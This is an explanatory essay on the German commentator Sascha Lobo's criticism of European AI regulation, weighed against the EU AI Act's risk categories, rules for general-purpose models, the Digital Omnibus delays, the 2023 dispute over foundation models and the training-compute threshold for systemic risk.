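# Sascha Lobo on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

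## Who Sascha Lobo is and what the EU AI Act does

Sascha Lobo, born in Berlin in 1975, is a German author, columnist and speaker who has written about the internet and its effects on society for about twenty years. He now focuses on artificial intelligence, which he expects to change the economy as deeply as industrialisation did. He thinks Germany and its neighbours are too quick to regulate AI and too slow to try it out. The European Union's main AI law is the AI Act, in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes strict duties on some others and leaves most alone.

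### Career and commercial interests

Lobo came to technology from advertising. In 2000 he founded an agency, which did not last. In 2005 he co-founded Riesenmaschine ("giant machine"), a group blog that won a Grimme Online Award, a German prize for web publishing, the following year. *Wir nennen es Arbeit* ("We call it work", 2006), which he wrote with Holm Friebe, is about people who make a living online without a permanent job. His later books covered society more broadly. *Realitätsschock* (2019) draws ten lessons from current events, with chapters on the climate, migration, the shift to the right and China, which he still cites to Germans as an example when he talks about AI in schools.

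Lobo likes to address the whole country. *Wo bist du, Netzgemeinde?* (Matteoni, 2014) describes a speech "on the state of the nation" that he gave at re:publica, an internet conference, in which he told Germany's online community that it had failed. His speaking agency still offers a talk called "The state of the nation". He has also written a weekly column for the website of the news magazine Der Spiegel since 2011.

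Lobo earns money from talks and from advice on digital change. Premium Speakers' *Sascha Lobo*, the agency's page about him, offers lectures on AI in medium-sized firms, finance and the media. It lists the trade-fair company Deutsche Messe, the Fraunhofer research organisation and Volkswagen among his consulting clients. With Christoph Kappes he runs Fortschrittsfabrik ("progress factory"), a consultancy for digital transformation. Podnews' *Zukunft verstehen. Wie Technik die Welt verändert* credits one of his podcasts to him and Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. Schwarz Digits' *Tech, AI & Butterflies* presents another, which he produces with the technology division of the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl. Experts from the group's companies are frequent guests.

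None of this shows whether his arguments are right. As an AI adviser, Lobo does better when companies believe that AI matters and that they are late, so he has a reason to stress both points, though both may be true. It is harder to say whether strict regulation helps or hurts his business, because it may put clients off AI projects but also leads firms to look for advisers.

### What he has said about AI rules

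Lobo often talks about AI in public, but less often about rules for it. Four of his statements are relevant to the subject, and they vary in how much of his original wording is available.

Two are interviews published in full. The Bavarian research institute bidt interviewed him at its Munich conference in 2023 and published the conversation as *We need something like the economic miracle in the AI sector*. He talks about education, fear of AI and the need for a positive story about progress. He hardly mentions regulation, apart from a passing remark about data protection.

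The other interview, *If we want to shape the future, we have to embrace this experiment*, deals more directly with regulation. Hort (2025) interviewed Lobo on 15 January 2025 for the company magazine of Kuka, where she works in corporate communications. When she raised international differences, he replied that Europeans "tend to see risks first and therefore regulate". He said he was not recommending laissez-faire and that "we need some form of regulation", but "we clearly need to loosen up". These few sentences are the fullest of the four statements on regulation in Lobo's own words. Kuka sells industrial robots, and in the same interview Lobo calls robotics the next big thing in AI.

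Lobo spoke with the journalist Paul Ronzheimer on a podcast in the autumn of 2026, and the recording is public. WinFuture's *Schwache KI-Strategie* (2026), a German technology site's report of 1 November, paraphrases most of the conversation. In the reporter's summary, overregulation, European digital policy and German data-protection rules all burden young companies. The only phrase quoted there, Lobo's description of Germany as the non-swimmers' pool of the world, is about cautious investors, not rules.

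The most strongly worded version of his case is behind a paywall. Without a subscription, readers of PwC Plus' *Lobo*, an entry in an article database run by the consultancy PwC, can see only a headline and a three-sentence summary, with no date or original outlet. The headline, set as a quotation, is a warning that Europe is endangering its economic future. According to the summary, AI will overturn the economy as the steam engine once did, and Germany and Europe should not put it in regulatory fetters that are too tight, or they will lose jobs and prosperity. The steam engine and the fetters may be Lobo's images or an editor's. In the Kuka interview, Lobo himself makes a similar comparison, to industrialisation in general.

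None of the four mentions the AI Act by name in the text that is openly available. They show an attitude to European regulation, but they are not evidence of his view on any particular article of the law. The list doesn't include Lobo's Spiegel columns from 2023 and 2024, when the Act was in its last negotiations and then adopted. If he took a position on particular provisions, it is probably in those columns. He also had two slots at the OMR conference on 7 May 2024, two weeks before the Act's final approval, but the programme lists only the times.

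### How the AI Act sorts AI by risk

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to write it into their own laws, as *EU-Gesetz zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, an explainer from the Catholic welfare organisation Caritas, points out. Policy analysts call it a horizontal law because one set of rules covers all industries. A company's obligations depend mainly on how much harm a given use of AI could cause. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act*, written just after the political agreement of December 2023, describes a law that bans some uses, requires oversight of others and leaves most unrestricted. Caritas likens this arrangement to a pyramid.

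The Act forbids the uses at the tip of the pyramid. The best-known is social scoring. A town council would break this rule if it rated residents on their private behaviour and then refused a nursery place to the children of people who paid their bills late. The left-wing magazine Jacobin (2024) also lists some forms of biometric identification, such as facial recognition, though people may still unlock their phones with their faces.

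The next category, high-risk systems, normally includes any system that helps to decide about people in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as education, hiring and access to essential services. Software that marks school-leaving exams is an example. These systems are legal, but the Act imposes its strictest duties short of a ban on them, both before they reach the market and while they are in use.

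The Act's transparency duties are much lighter, and rest on the idea that people should know when they are dealing with a machine or something a machine has made. For example, a customer who types a complaint into a phone company's website chat has a right to know that no human is answering, unless this is obvious. Most summaries of the Act show these duties as a layer of the pyramid between high and minimal risk, which is slightly misleading because they can also apply to high-risk systems.

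All other AI systems count as minimal risk, and the Act adds no special duties for them. Jacobin cites the European Commission's examples, spam filters and AI in video games, and reports that the Commission expects most AI systems used in Europe to fall into this category. If that is right, the high-risk rules themselves should have little effect on the typical European company that uses AI, though it may still have to spend time or money finding out that they do not apply.

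The same software can fall into different categories depending on its use. Suppose a software company sells a furniture chain one chatbot for two jobs. The first is drafting sofa advertisements in the marketing department. Advertising copy is not on the list of sensitive areas, so only transparency duties apply. The employee using the chatbot must be able to tell that a machine is answering, and almost certainly can here. The software company must also mark the generated text as artificial in a form that other software can detect. If the chain also used the tool to make a lifelike fake video of a real person, the chain would have to disclose that the video was artificial.

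In the personnel department, the chatbot reads applications and ranks the candidates. Because hiring is on the list, the system is now high-risk. The software company has to look for risks, such as a tendency to mark down older applicants, and reduce them. It also has to examine the data behind the system, document how the system works, and design it to keep records of its operation and let a person step in. The furniture chain must have competent staff supervise the chatbot and must tell applicants that such a system plays a part in the decision about them.

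The code may be identical in both departments, but an applicant can lose the chance of a job through a faulty ranking and never learn why, while a bad sofa advertisement does little harm. This distinction fits the Act's purpose as Schwartmann and Köhler describe it in *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt*: AI should respect personal rights and the ban on discrimination, and users should be able to follow how it works. A general complaint about European AI rules therefore covers very different cases, because a start-up that writes advertising software faces quite different costs under the Act from one that ranks applicants.

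### General-purpose AI models

The categories above apply to AI systems, meaning finished products with a purpose. A chatbot contains a model, the trained network that produces the text, and one model can be used in thousands of different products. During the 2023 negotiations, large models trained on broad data that can serve as the basis for many tasks were usually called foundation models. The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing, defining it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many different products. The models behind ChatGPT are the most familiar example.

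Sorting general-purpose AI models by use does not work well, because their developers cannot know all the uses in advance. The Act therefore has separate rules for them, which nearly deadlocked the negotiations in 2023. Developers must keep technical documentation and give other companies enough information to build on the model responsibly. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

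The Act classifies the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and it presumes this risk when a model's training used more than a set amount of computation. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

If the software company in the example had built its chatbot on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI would have duties for the model, the software company for the chatbot, and the furniture chain for how it uses the chatbot. OpenAI's duties for the model would be the same whether the chatbot was used to sell sofas or rank applicants.

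Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see in this part of the law a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, with legislators acting before a technology causes trouble. They think this may ease the worry that regulators always lag behind, but they doubt whether the rules are enforceable, democratically legitimate and able to keep up with later technology. Their description is close to Lobo's criticism that Europeans see risks first and therefore regulate, though they consider this approach at least a possible advantage.

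### From proposal to law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, reached a provisional agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council approved it on 21 May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

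Basic Thinking (2024), a German technology blog, commented that the Act changed nothing for the moment, because its parts take effect in stages. The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Parliament adopted this amendment in June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

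None of the Act's duties applied yet when Lobo told Kuka's magazine in January 2025 that Europe needed to loosen up, and the heaviest still did not apply when WinFuture reported his complaint about overregulation in November 2026. A law can burden companies even before it binds them, if they prepare for it early or put off a project until they know what it will require.

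## Lobo's argument that tight rules endanger Europe's prosperity

Lobo gave the interview headlined "Europa gefährdet seine wirtschaftliche Zukunft" ("Europe is endangering its economic future") no later than March 2025, when PwC Plus already listed it. The Commission did not propose loosening the AI Act until November of that year. Because the open part of the interview is an editor's summary, the reasoning behind it has to come partly from Lobo's other statements. The argument needs four premises:

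1. AI will change the economy as deeply as the steam engine did.
2. Countries that are slow to build or use AI lose jobs and wealth.
3. Tight rules slow down the building and use of AI.
4. The wealth lost in this way matters more than the harm the rules prevent.

Lobo often states the first premise in his own words, and reports of his talks attribute the second to him, at least for Germany. He states the third only in part, since he calls for looser rules without saying how a particular rule holds a company back. He does not state the fourth, but the conclusion requires it, because a rule can cost money and still be worth having.

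### The steam engine

Lobo explained his comparison with industrialisation by telling Hort that cities and logistics depend directly on industrialisation, and that people would still be living in villages without it. Premium Speakers quotes him as putting AI "on at least the same level as the industrial revolution" and probably above the wheel, the computer and the internet. He gives no date for this forecast and no figure for growth or employment, so it is hard to say what would prove it wrong.

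On the World Economic Forum's podcast from Davos in 2026, the economic historian Carl-Benedikt Frey argued that if people had only automated things since 1800, they would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no aeroplanes, vaccines or computers. Most material progress came from doing things that nobody could previously have imagined. Many of Lobo's examples are of automation. He speaks of an age of "efficiency radicalism", and he admires the shopping platform Temu because its sales data flow straight back to factories that can make a single pair of trainers at a profit. If AI only automated existing work, its effect would be closer to that of cheap textiles than to that of the whole industrial revolution, with which Lobo compares it. Lobo could reply that AI also makes new things possible. According to his agency, his lecture on medicine features AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system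 that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Steam also took decades to raise productivity much. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that it added very little to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its largest effect after 1850, some eighty years after James Watt's patent. On that timescale, a sixteen-month delay to a new product would hardly matter. AI is likely to spread much faster, because it runs on computers and networks that companies already own. If so, the steam engine is a poor guide to how urgent the change is, though it still gives an idea of how large the change may be.

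Germany regulated steam too. In 1866, a year after a boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, boiler owners in the city founded an association to inspect their machines, a forerunner of today's TÜV testing companies. Germany industrialised rapidly in the following decades, so safety checks and rapid growth can go together. But the history also partly supports Lobo, because the owners were responding to a danger they had seen, whereas the AI Act tries to anticipate many of the dangers it covers.

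### What slow countries lose

Lobo set out his second premise most fully in a 2024 talk at Orgatec, an office trade fair in Cologne. According to *Sascha Lobo: An AI jolt must go through Germany*, a report by the office furnishing industry association IBA, he warned that Germany could not keep its prosperity if it lagged behind in AI. As evidence, he said Germany invested 1.4% of GDP in information and communication technology, a much smaller share than Sweden, France, Britain or the United States. The report gives no year or source for the figure.

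*Europe 2031*, a scenario from June 2026, gives a similar warning in fictional form. It follows an official in the Commission's trade department from the day the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a cheap and powerful model. Europe reacts too slowly, loses influence and eventually cannot pay for its welfare systems. As fiction, the scenario illustrates how decline might happen without being evidence that it is likely.

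German history suggests otherwise. Germany took up steam decades after Britain, yet its steel output overtook Britain's in the 1890s. A latecomer can buy machines that others have already improved and avoid their mistakes. AI may be different, perhaps because the leading companies use their profits and data to pull further ahead each year, but Lobo would need to show this.

Fast adoption also destroys some jobs, which further complicates the premise. Lobo accepted in his 2023 interview with bidt that "some people may have less work to do", but expected productivity to rise elsewhere. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Bellikli and Fras (2024), in *Economist Daron Acemoğlu*, that he did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment within two decades. That forecast is almost three years old, and models have improved greatly since. Lobo's warning about jobs holds only if companies that fall behind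 foreign competitors shed more workers than they would by automating.

### Building models and using them

A country can be slow at building AI, at using it, or at both. Most of the wealth from steam went to people who ran mills, mines and railways, few of whom built engines. If AI is similar, Europe could do well with American or Chinese models, and the AI Act's rules for model developers would matter less to Europe's prosperity than the rules for hospitals, banks and employers. Lobo's advice to companies is mostly about using AI.

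Europe is clearly behind in building large models. Fritzi Köhler-Geib, a member of the German central bank's executive board, places it behind the United States and China. In the Bundesbank's *Interview with Fritzi Köhler-Geib*, she cites the American company Anthropic, whose latest models had been blocked, as a recent example. The risk that someone else can cut off the supply is the best argument for building models in Europe, even if most of the money is in using them.

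Germany has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other European country, but its companies are mostly still experimenting, according to *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats. In 2025, 20% of EU companies with ten or more employees used some form of AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania. Companies in both countries are subject to the same AI Act and the same General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, so something else must account for most of that difference. The survey doesn't measure how many companies would use AI if both laws were looser.

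It is also becoming harder to separate the people who build AI systems from those who use them. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm imagines a maths teacher in 2028 who spends a weekend making a weekly quiz that sets each pupil homework at the right level. Grimm built a version in twenty minutes. The Act would class the quiz as high-risk because it evaluates learning outcomes and uses them to steer a pupil's education. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people, and the teacher might need a lawyer to find out whether the quiz does that. Of all the objections to the Act, this one best fits Lobo's call for experiment. In 2021 legislators could reasonably assume that only companies with some staff made educational software, but that is no longer true.

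### How much of the lag comes from the AI Act

The best-known critic of EU digital rules is Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. His 2024 competitiveness report for the Commission counted about a hundred EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. In a speech on 16 September 2025, he called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and asked for a pause in its high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a newsletter article arguing that the Act puts Europe further behind, quotes his warning from the same day that citizens "see us failing to match the speed of change elsewhere". It also cites Gabriele Mazzini, the main drafter of the Commission's proposal, who said that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws.

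Draghi and Mazzini know EU lawmaking in more detail than Lobo claims to, and their criticism lends his case some weight, but it does not show how much the Act costs. *The EU AI Act*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking anyone who says the Act is destroying European AI how it is doing so. The author thinks people often repeat the claim without knowing what the law requires.

The available cost figures are forecasts based on a draft of the law, because its main duties do not apply yet and nobody has been able to measure what complying with them costs. For the Commission's 2021 proposal, consultants multiplied the hours they expected each duty to take by typical wages. They estimated a cost of about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. A company with no quality-management system would need a further €193,000 to €330,000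 to set one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of tech regulation, used the same study to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. The consultants objected that most AI systems would not be high-risk and that many companies already did part of the work.

There is much better evidence that European rules slow digital business for the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, than for the AI Act. Demirer and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud provider to compare companies in the EU with similar ones in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than expected from the comparison. The economists calculated that this was equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data, a figure Draghi used in his speech. The study did not measure the value of the privacy people gained.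 Its findings fit Lobo's own remarks, in which data protection is the one area of law he has singled out. He told bidt that "somewhere between data protection and 'diesel engines are cool'" Germany had lost its positive story about progress.

Money, energy and chips probably explain more of the gap in building models than regulation does. Convoco's podcast *Why Europe has already lost the AI Race*, whose guest also complains about early regulation, lists a well-funded start-up scene, cheap power for data centres and access to graphics processors as a country's needs. Draghi's report found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and that EU start-ups received about 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups. Britain has left the EU and has no AI Act, yet Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment there at $4.5 billion in 2024, against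 $109 billion in the United States, whose economy is about eight times as large. In DW's *AI* (2026), the economist and Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion stresses better research funding and more venture capital.

The IBA report of the Orgatec talk supports this reading. It names low investment, a perfectionist work culture and fear of AI as obstacles, but doesn't mention regulation. France and Sweden, which Lobo cited as investing more than Germany, are subject to the same EU laws.

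Rules can also help business. At a San Francisco conference in April 2026, Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, rejected the charge that they stifle innovation. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) describes the attraction for investors as a stable set of rules, perhaps stricter than elsewhere but the same in every member state. If the alternative to the AI Act is 27 national laws, a company that sells across Europe may prefer the Act. Brunner's argument is weaker when the common rules are unclear or their dates keep changing.

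Rules appear to slow European AI, but the best evidence for this concerns data protection rules. The AI Act may have discouraged some projects in advance, but it cannot have caused Europe's lag in large models. That lag was already clear when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, long before any of the Act's duties applied.

### Weighing growth against harm

Lobo acknowledges that AI does harm. He told bidt that the big question was how to limit its negative effects and amplify the positive ones. The technology researcher Reinhard Heil, interviewing a science-fiction author, paraphrased Lobo as saying that AI companies talk about speculative future dangers to distract from present ones. If that paraphrase is accurate, Lobo takes seriously the everyday harms that the high-risk rules address, such as a faulty ranking of job applicants.

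Weighing the rules would require estimating both the growth they prevent and the harm they prevent. As an illustration, if they cut EU growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the economy would be about 2% smaller after twenty years, a loss of more than €300 billion a year at its present size. That money could pay for many hospitals and pensions, and it would be hard to justify losing it to prevent a few thousand unfair rejections. But nobody has shown that the effect is that large, and it might be zero. The harm is just as hard to count, because much of it stays hidden. It also falls on particular people, who may get no share of the extra growth from looser rules.

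Lobo accepts "some form of regulation", so he only has to show that some of the Act's rules do more harm than good, not that the whole Act does. The rules for the homework quiz are a plausible example, unlike a ban on social scoring. Concern about AI's risks can also go together with concern about Europe falling behind. Acemoglu, for example, wants effective rules for AI and also thinks Germany and Europe should not be bystanders to its development.

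### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI mainly changed dates. Vera Lúcia Raposo, writing for Verfassungsblog in September 2026, sets out the main ones:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems that are safety components of other products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
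| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |

The amendment also created an EU-wide regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test new systems for a limited time under an authority's supervision, with priority for smaller companies. It tried to spare manufacturers duplicate safety assessments. It also banned AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, with compliance due by December 2026.

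Other parts of the Act went ahead. Bergt (2026), in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, reported on 31 July that more rules would take effect at the start of August, with watermarks for AI-made images as the main example. Watermarking is one of the Act's transparency duties, some of which apply later to systems already on the market. Since August, the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models who break the rules in force since 2025.

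Supporters of the Act disliked the amendment from the start. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now had lobbied hard for the law and feared losing what they had won. It also reports that the Trump administration had pressed the EU to go easier on large American AI companies. Gstrein argues in *The EU AI Act* that the proposal's lack of vision threatens constitutional governance of AI, meaning governance bound by fundamental rights and the rule of law.

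Raposo is dissatisfied for nearly the opposite reason, believing that the Act overregulates. Companies can show compliance by following common technical standards, but the standards bodies have not finished writing them, and one standard has to serve fields as different as health care and policing. Too few testing organisations are qualified to carry out the assessments. A start-up unsure which assessments it needs may remain unsure for longer, and Raposo points out that uncertainty favours companies with plenty of lawyers and money. Sandboxes offer little reward, since a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith escapes fines but remains liable for any harm it causes.

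The amendment includes some of the loosening Lobo asked for. Until December 2027, a company can try out software for ranking applicants without the Act's high-risk duties, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. But Lobo also told Hort that people must "try out in a structured way" how the AI transformation works, and the amendment delayed sandboxes, the part of the Act closest to that idea. The amendment also did not settle the dispute over data protection. The EU is handling that in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, and Berjon, a technology strategist, was still sending advice to the negotiators in late September 2026.

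Lobo has made no known public comment on the Omnibus. According to WinFuture's paraphrase, he was still complaining of overregulation when he spoke to Ronzheimer that autumn.

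## The AI Act negotiations and the dispute over foundation models

In early 2023, while the European Parliament was working out its position on the AI Act, Lobo used his Spiegel column to compare the upheaval he expected from systems like ChatGPT with industrialisation. *Wo stehen wir?*, an essay by the philosopher Misselhorn from April of that year, reports this comparison in one sentence, without his reasons. She adds that companies need little capital to use such systems but only a few have the servers and training data to supply them, a point that mattered in the negotiations. No known statement by Lobo addresses Italy's block of ChatGPT, the negotiations or foundation models, so it is unclear which side he took, though the dispute can still be used to test his general argument against tight rules.

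### Italy's block of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. According to Verfassungsblog's *Squaring the Circle* (2023), the company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. DW's *EU* (2023) reports that, to have the block lifted, OpenAI had to explain more openly how it handled users' data, get permission before training on it and control minors' access. The service returned on 28 April.

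The Garante acted under the GDPR because the AI Act was still a draft, so the block is evidence about data protection rules. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of the sudden loss of access by comparing programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first paper, in 2023, they found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to bypass the block. With a much larger sample in 2024, they found that less experienced programmers briefly did more and better work without ChatGPT, and that experienced ones did less on routine tasks. This is weak support for Lobo at best, though four weeks without an early chatbot are little guide to how much harm losing today's far more capable systems would do.

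That spring, Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who helped draft Parliament's text, came closer to Lobo's argument than any other politician. He told DW that Europe needed more optimism because it was already behind, and that most of his colleagues were acting out of fear. If the rules became too complicated, he said, companies would develop their systems elsewhere and treat Europe as "only a consumer country, so to speak".

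### How the talks broke down

The Commission's 2021 draft had no obvious place for models with many uses. That mattered little until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to Gstrein and colleagues. The national governments had agreed their own position a week after the release, leaving the details of any duties for general-purpose systems to later rules.

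Parliament went further in June 2023. Its text required developers of foundation models to look for risks, test their models and document them, whatever products the models ended up in. Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office, described this as looking at the whole value chain, so that a developer can deal with a problem such as language bias before it spreads to every product built on the model.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated over the two texts in the trilogue, the closed meetings in which they agree on a law. *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), by Jascha Bareis on Verfassungsblog, describes a tiered plan from Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council. The stricter rules would apply only to "high-impact" models. They included red-teaming before release, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and outside audits afterwards. France, Germany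 and Italy rejected the plan. According to Köver's *Deutschland will Basis-Modelle wie ChatGPT nicht regulieren*, Parliament's negotiators walked out of the meeting on 10 November.

Later that month the three governments set out their alternative in a two-page non-paper, an informal document for discussion. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would publish a model card describing how the model works, what it can do and where it fails, along with the results of safety tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them after an observation period and an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the breaches.

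Bareis dismissed the code in the non-paper as lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions. This is a little unfair, because the non-paper did foresee checks, but a developer could have ignored the code for a long time without penalty. The three governments welcomed the Act, but they preferred to regulate finished general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them.

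Germany's ministers defended the proposal in terms that Lobo might have used. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, said Germany had to regulate applications, not technology, if it wanted to be among the world's leaders in AI, and he warned against competing to regulate fastest and hardest. Robert Habeck, the economics minister, agreed, as did Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that was building language models. In France, Mistral's chief lobbyist, Cédric O, said the Act could "kill" his company. Köver points out that O had wanted stricter AI rules when he was France's digital minister.

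The competitive argument was weaker then than it sounds. On 30 October President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful American models to report their safety tests to the government, so Europe would not have been alone in regulating models. The argument became stronger in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order.

Negotiations resumed on 6 December and produced a deal after some 36 hours of talks over three days. The three governments lost on the main point, since the compromise imposes binding duties on all general-purpose models and extra duties on those with systemic risk, the two-tier system they had opposed. They did get some relief, as developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, are also exempt from most of the basic duties unless they pose systemic risk. Some people feared that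 the three might still stop the law, but the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, as Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reports. Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. When the code of practice came out in July 2025, Mistral signed it and Meta refused.

### Regulating models or uses

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued against rules for foundation models in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. He called the foundation model an engine and argued that nobody can regulate an engine "devoid of usage". People can write malware in the programming language C, he said, but the law bans the malware rather than the language. In Mensch's view a language model is only a more abstract way to program a computer, so it needs no new kind of law.

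The comparison works well for harms that arise in a particular use, but less well for harms that come with the model. Whether software ranks job applicants unfairly, for example, depends partly on the employer's criteria and data, which the model's developer doesn't see. By contrast, a model, unlike the C language, may have learned instructions for making a poison from its training data, and every product built on it can then give them out unless someone prevents it.

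At a press briefing held during the final talks and transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, offered a different comparison. She said that clay suppliers must make sure their clay is not toxic, because they know people will shape it into vases and ashtrays, but that the people who shape it and those who buy the results have duties too. She rejected the objection that developers cannot foresee every use, arguing that a technology with unforeseeable uses would be high-risk by definition. By that reasoning an ordinary computer would also be high-risk, which is roughly Mensch's point.

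Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, made an economic argument in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). Economists who study law often recommend putting a duty on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For example, a developer might be able to remove a fault from a model for €1 million, while each company using the model would have to spend €10,000 to work around it. Fixing the model would save €9 million if a thousand companies used it, but if only fifty did, the workarounds would cost less. The argument is therefore strongest for widely used models, and for faults the developer can find without knowing the final product.

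Mensch's opponents disagreed about how far the duties should go. Daniel Privitera, who headed the German AI risk centre KIRA, wanted to keep strict rules only for the strongest models. He told Visser (*AI Act*, 2023) that Europe would harm itself by letting American developers write their own rules. Hacker wanted basic safety duties for all foundation models and found the December deal too weak. He also wanted to ban fully open releases above a certain level of capability, because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Such a ban would have hurt Mistral's business much more than the deal did.

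### Who would carry the burden

Even opponents of tight rules have reason to disagree with Mensch, because leaving the model free of binding rules does not remove the risk or the paperwork. Bareis argued that self-regulation would move the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of public agencies and smaller firms. A five-person company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model still has to meet the Act's high-risk duties. To do so, it needs information that only the model's developer can provide, and it has little power to make a company like OpenAI provide it. A model card would have helped, but the developer would have faced no penalty for leaving things out.

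The cost to developers looked modest. Hacker cited a study by the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, that put the cost of developing an advanced model at about €60 million and the cost of complying with Parliament's text at about 1% of that, or €600,000. This was a forecast from an organisation that favours regulation. But Mistral raised €385 million that December, so the real compliance cost would have had to be many times higher to put it out of business. Delays and legal disputes, over copyright for example, might cost more than the compliance work, and those costs are much harder to estimate.

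A better objection is that developers can keep their models out of Europe. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next image-and-text models in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Its main complaint was again about the GDPR. If rules for developers often had this effect, the smaller firms that build on their models would lose far more than they gained from better documentation.

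Someone who mainly wants Europe to build its own large models therefore has reason to prefer Mensch's position. Most of Lobo's advice is for companies that only use AI, and they seem better off if developers have a few binding duties, as long as the models stay available. The case for the systemic-risk tier is less clear, because it rests partly on dangers such as terrorists getting help with biological weapons, and Lobo is reportedly sceptical of talk about speculative dangers. His premises would fit a law that makes developers share information but requires less testing for remote dangers, though he has not proposed one.

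Small firms that adapted an existing model could have ended up with a developer's duties. The Commission eased this worry in July 2025 with guidelines under which this normally happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Very few small firms come close to that.

### The compute threshold

The negotiators identified models with systemic risk by the computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). Spain first suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations. Hacker preferred 10^24 because he feared the higher figure would miss every model then on the market. The negotiators settled on 10^25, and he thought only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others had crossed it.

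A simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

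| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The first and last rows approximate two models that Meta released in 2024. The middle row shows that a developer can cross the threshold by training a model for longer, without making it larger.

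Some models use only part of their network for each token, and the formula counts only the active parameters. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released around the time of the December deal, has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. It beat GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on many tests. Hacker took it as a sign that the threshold would miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was stronger evidence for his view. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests.

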